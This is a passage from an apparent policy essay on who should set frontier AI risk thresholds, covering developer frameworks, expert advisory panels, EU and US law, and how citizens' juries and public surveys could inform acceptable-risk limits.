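One argument for letting developers set thresholds for now is that nobody knows how to write good ones. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that nuclear regulators deal with a limited set of accidents, whereas AI might cause harm in many poorly understood ways, and the models that worry people most don't exist yet. Mature risk management could take decades to develop. He wants companies to publish rough commitments early, try them out and keep revising them, as they do with software. He would judge a company by how often it revises its framework and whether it eventually answers the questions it has listed as open. Karnofsky joined Anthropic a month after publishing this, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is sound.

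Others worry more about what governments would do. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that licensing shuts out competitors and makes products more alike. It notes that Anthropic, without being legally required to, discovered the dangers of its Mythos model through its own testing and then gave a small group of companies access so they could improve their cyber defences. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building up the government's ability to act later.

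The Mythos case shows that a company can be careful without a law, but it's weak evidence of how another company would act, or how the same company would act under more pressure. A developer that may rewrite its thresholds at any time can tighten them, but it can also loosen them when a model gets close, and models were already getting close in 2025. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks and that a revised model might reach the threshold within months.

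Newman and colleagues want government, academia and civil society to help set risk thresholds as well as check them, because the risks fall on everyone. They argue that food and drug makers don't have the final say on the safety of their own products. The think tank CFG found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. Douglas writes that US agencies set the acceptable risk from chemicals that damage DNA at a one in a million chance of cancer over a lifetime. If 300 million people were exposed for life at that level, about 300 of them would get cancer from it. People who object to that limit know what it is and whom to complain to.

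Nothing similar exists for AI. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments set out to define the point at which AI risks would be severe without protections. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that nobody has published an authoritative, generally accepted set of thresholds.

Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024, mostly members of a network run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that companies might understate risks to stay below them. They disagreed about how to justify a particular threshold. Schuett and colleagues admit that they assumed in the questionnaire that thresholds were worth having, which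 some respondents doubted.

A government can also decide badly. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic switch off two of its models worldwide, then reversed the decision 18 days later. Neither decision followed a statutory process. Whether or not the shutdown was justified, a company can't plan for a limit that officials announce only when they enforce it.

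The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Karnofsky's argument is mainly about methods, which developers do need to keep revising, while Newman and colleagues are mainly concerned with how much harm to accept. A public body could set a limit of, say, two additional attacks a year, and developers could keep improving the tests that show whether a model stays within it. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* treats regulators as ultimately the most legitimate people to set such limits, but recommends that companies set their own in the meantime.

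### Panels that advise governments

Most officials can't read a risk report critically, so governments have turned to panels of experts to summarise the evidence. Three matter most:

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, leads the writers. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominate advisers | The Secretary-General draws up a shortlist and member states appoint 40 people | The European Commission picks up to 60 people who have applied |
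| Protection against conflicts of interest | The writers decide the content, and the governments' nominees can only comment | Members serve as individuals and have to disclose conflicts, but the first report includes no declarations | Members must be independent of AI companies and publish a declaration of interests |
| Disciplines | Computer science above all. Advisers to the 2025 edition included an economist, a sociologist and a safety engineer | A mixture of disciplines and regions | Mostly technical, such as model testing, cybersecurity and risk assessment |

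The EU's panel has the strictest rule on independence. It excludes everyone who currently works for a developer, and so loses many of the people who are best at elicitation. Besides advising, it can formally alert the Commission to a dangerous model. The hospital technician would probably not qualify for it. The panels aren't fully independent of each other. Bengio also helped to write the EU's code of practice, so agreement between that code and the International AI Safety Report is weaker evidence than it would be if the two had no contributors in common.

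The UN panel published a preliminary report in 2026, and critics responded within weeks. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, list several problems:

- The panel warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but its own claims about what AI can do rest heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them.
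- It is supposed to document disagreement, but it presents a broad consensus and notes only that "no member endorses every point".
- It names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions.
- It concentrates on catastrophic risks, which some of its best-known members study, without explaining how it ranked the topics.

Tucker and colleagues say that none of this proves the panel is biased. They want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, published declarations, and a fund that pools donors' money so that no government's contribution pays for a particular piece of work. One of them, Dignum, sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so they have some stake in it.

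The panel can reasonably defend using developers' evidence. Developers produce most of the evidence about the newest models, so without it the panel would have little to say about them. But it could mark which claims came from a developer and say how much it had discounted them, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's staff survey. The complaint about disagreement is harder to answer. If 25 of the 40 members think a risk is urgent and 15 don't, a minister needs to know that, and wouldn't learn it from a sentence about broad agreement.

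Governments can influence such panels too. Tucker and colleagues point out that member states approve the climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line, and that it's unclear whether they will do anything similar with the AI panel's reports.

### What the law requires

In December 2026 the law still leaves most assessment, and most decisions about acceptable risk, to developers.

The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell the most capable models in the EU to evaluate them and assess the serious risks. A company that signs the Act's voluntary code must describe and justify the level of risk it will accept. It must also have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company looked for qualified evaluators early and found none. The European Commission can run its own evaluations or appoint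 experts to run them, including members of the Act's scientific panel.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish the thresholds they use and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators took part, though a company can comply by reporting that none did. Illinois will require compliance audits from 2028, so these will probably check whether a company followed its own rules, not whether those rules accept too much risk.

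These laws have their own thresholds, such as the $500 million in annual revenue above which Illinois will require audits. Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to include ways to update such figures and to replace the measure if it stops working. Otherwise a small company with a very dangerous model could escape a law written for big companies.

No US federal statute requires an outside assessment. A Senate bill introduced in 2025 by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and ban the release of advanced models that don't take part. The House bill on licensed verifiers would rely on private firms. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

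### What people without training can add

The hospital regulator's $380 million is partly a judgement about how bad it is to have an operation cancelled, and patients know more about that than engineers do. Opinion polls don't capture this kind of knowledge. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians, cited by Bommasani and colleagues, 48% felt worried or pessimistic about generative AI, and 38% felt optimistic or excited. The survey measured mood, so a minister can't tell from it how many attacks people would accept in exchange for cheaper software.

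In 2019, researchers in England assembled two citizens' juries of 18 people each, who deliberated for five days on whether AI systems should be accurate or able to explain their decisions, since the more accurate system may be unable to explain itself. For medical decisions, such as diagnosing a stroke, the jurors preferred accuracy. For decisions about jobs and criminal justice, they valued an explanation at least as much as accuracy. Jurors didn't need to know how a neural network works to draw this distinction, and a single rule written by engineers could easily have missed it.

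Lay people are less reliable when asked for a probability. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event before and after Soares spoke about a book he had co-written, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Kestin put counterarguments to Soares for roughly half of the event, which lasted about an hour. The 89 people who answered both surveys, out of about 180, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent, if companies went largely unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%.

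| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. They may have learned something that the others already knew. But the groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers moved away from the self-described experts, as we would expect if an hour with a persuasive speaker had swayed them too far. The expert group is too small to settle the question, since its two decreases could be due to chance. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to come, that people may have felt pressure to report more worry, and that a different speaker might have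 had a different effect.

An hour with one speaker can evidently change people's priorities as well as their predictions. Before the event, 73% of the audience strongly agreed that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and afterwards 85% did. The share who agreed at all rose from 93% to 96%.

A government that wants the public's help setting a risk threshold could pick people by lot, give them the assessors' probability range, and ask how much harm they would accept and for what benefit. It should invite speakers who disagree and have two separate juries hear them in opposite orders. If the juries reach different limits, the order of the speakers may have mattered more than the arguments, and the government should repeat the exercise before writing either limit into law.
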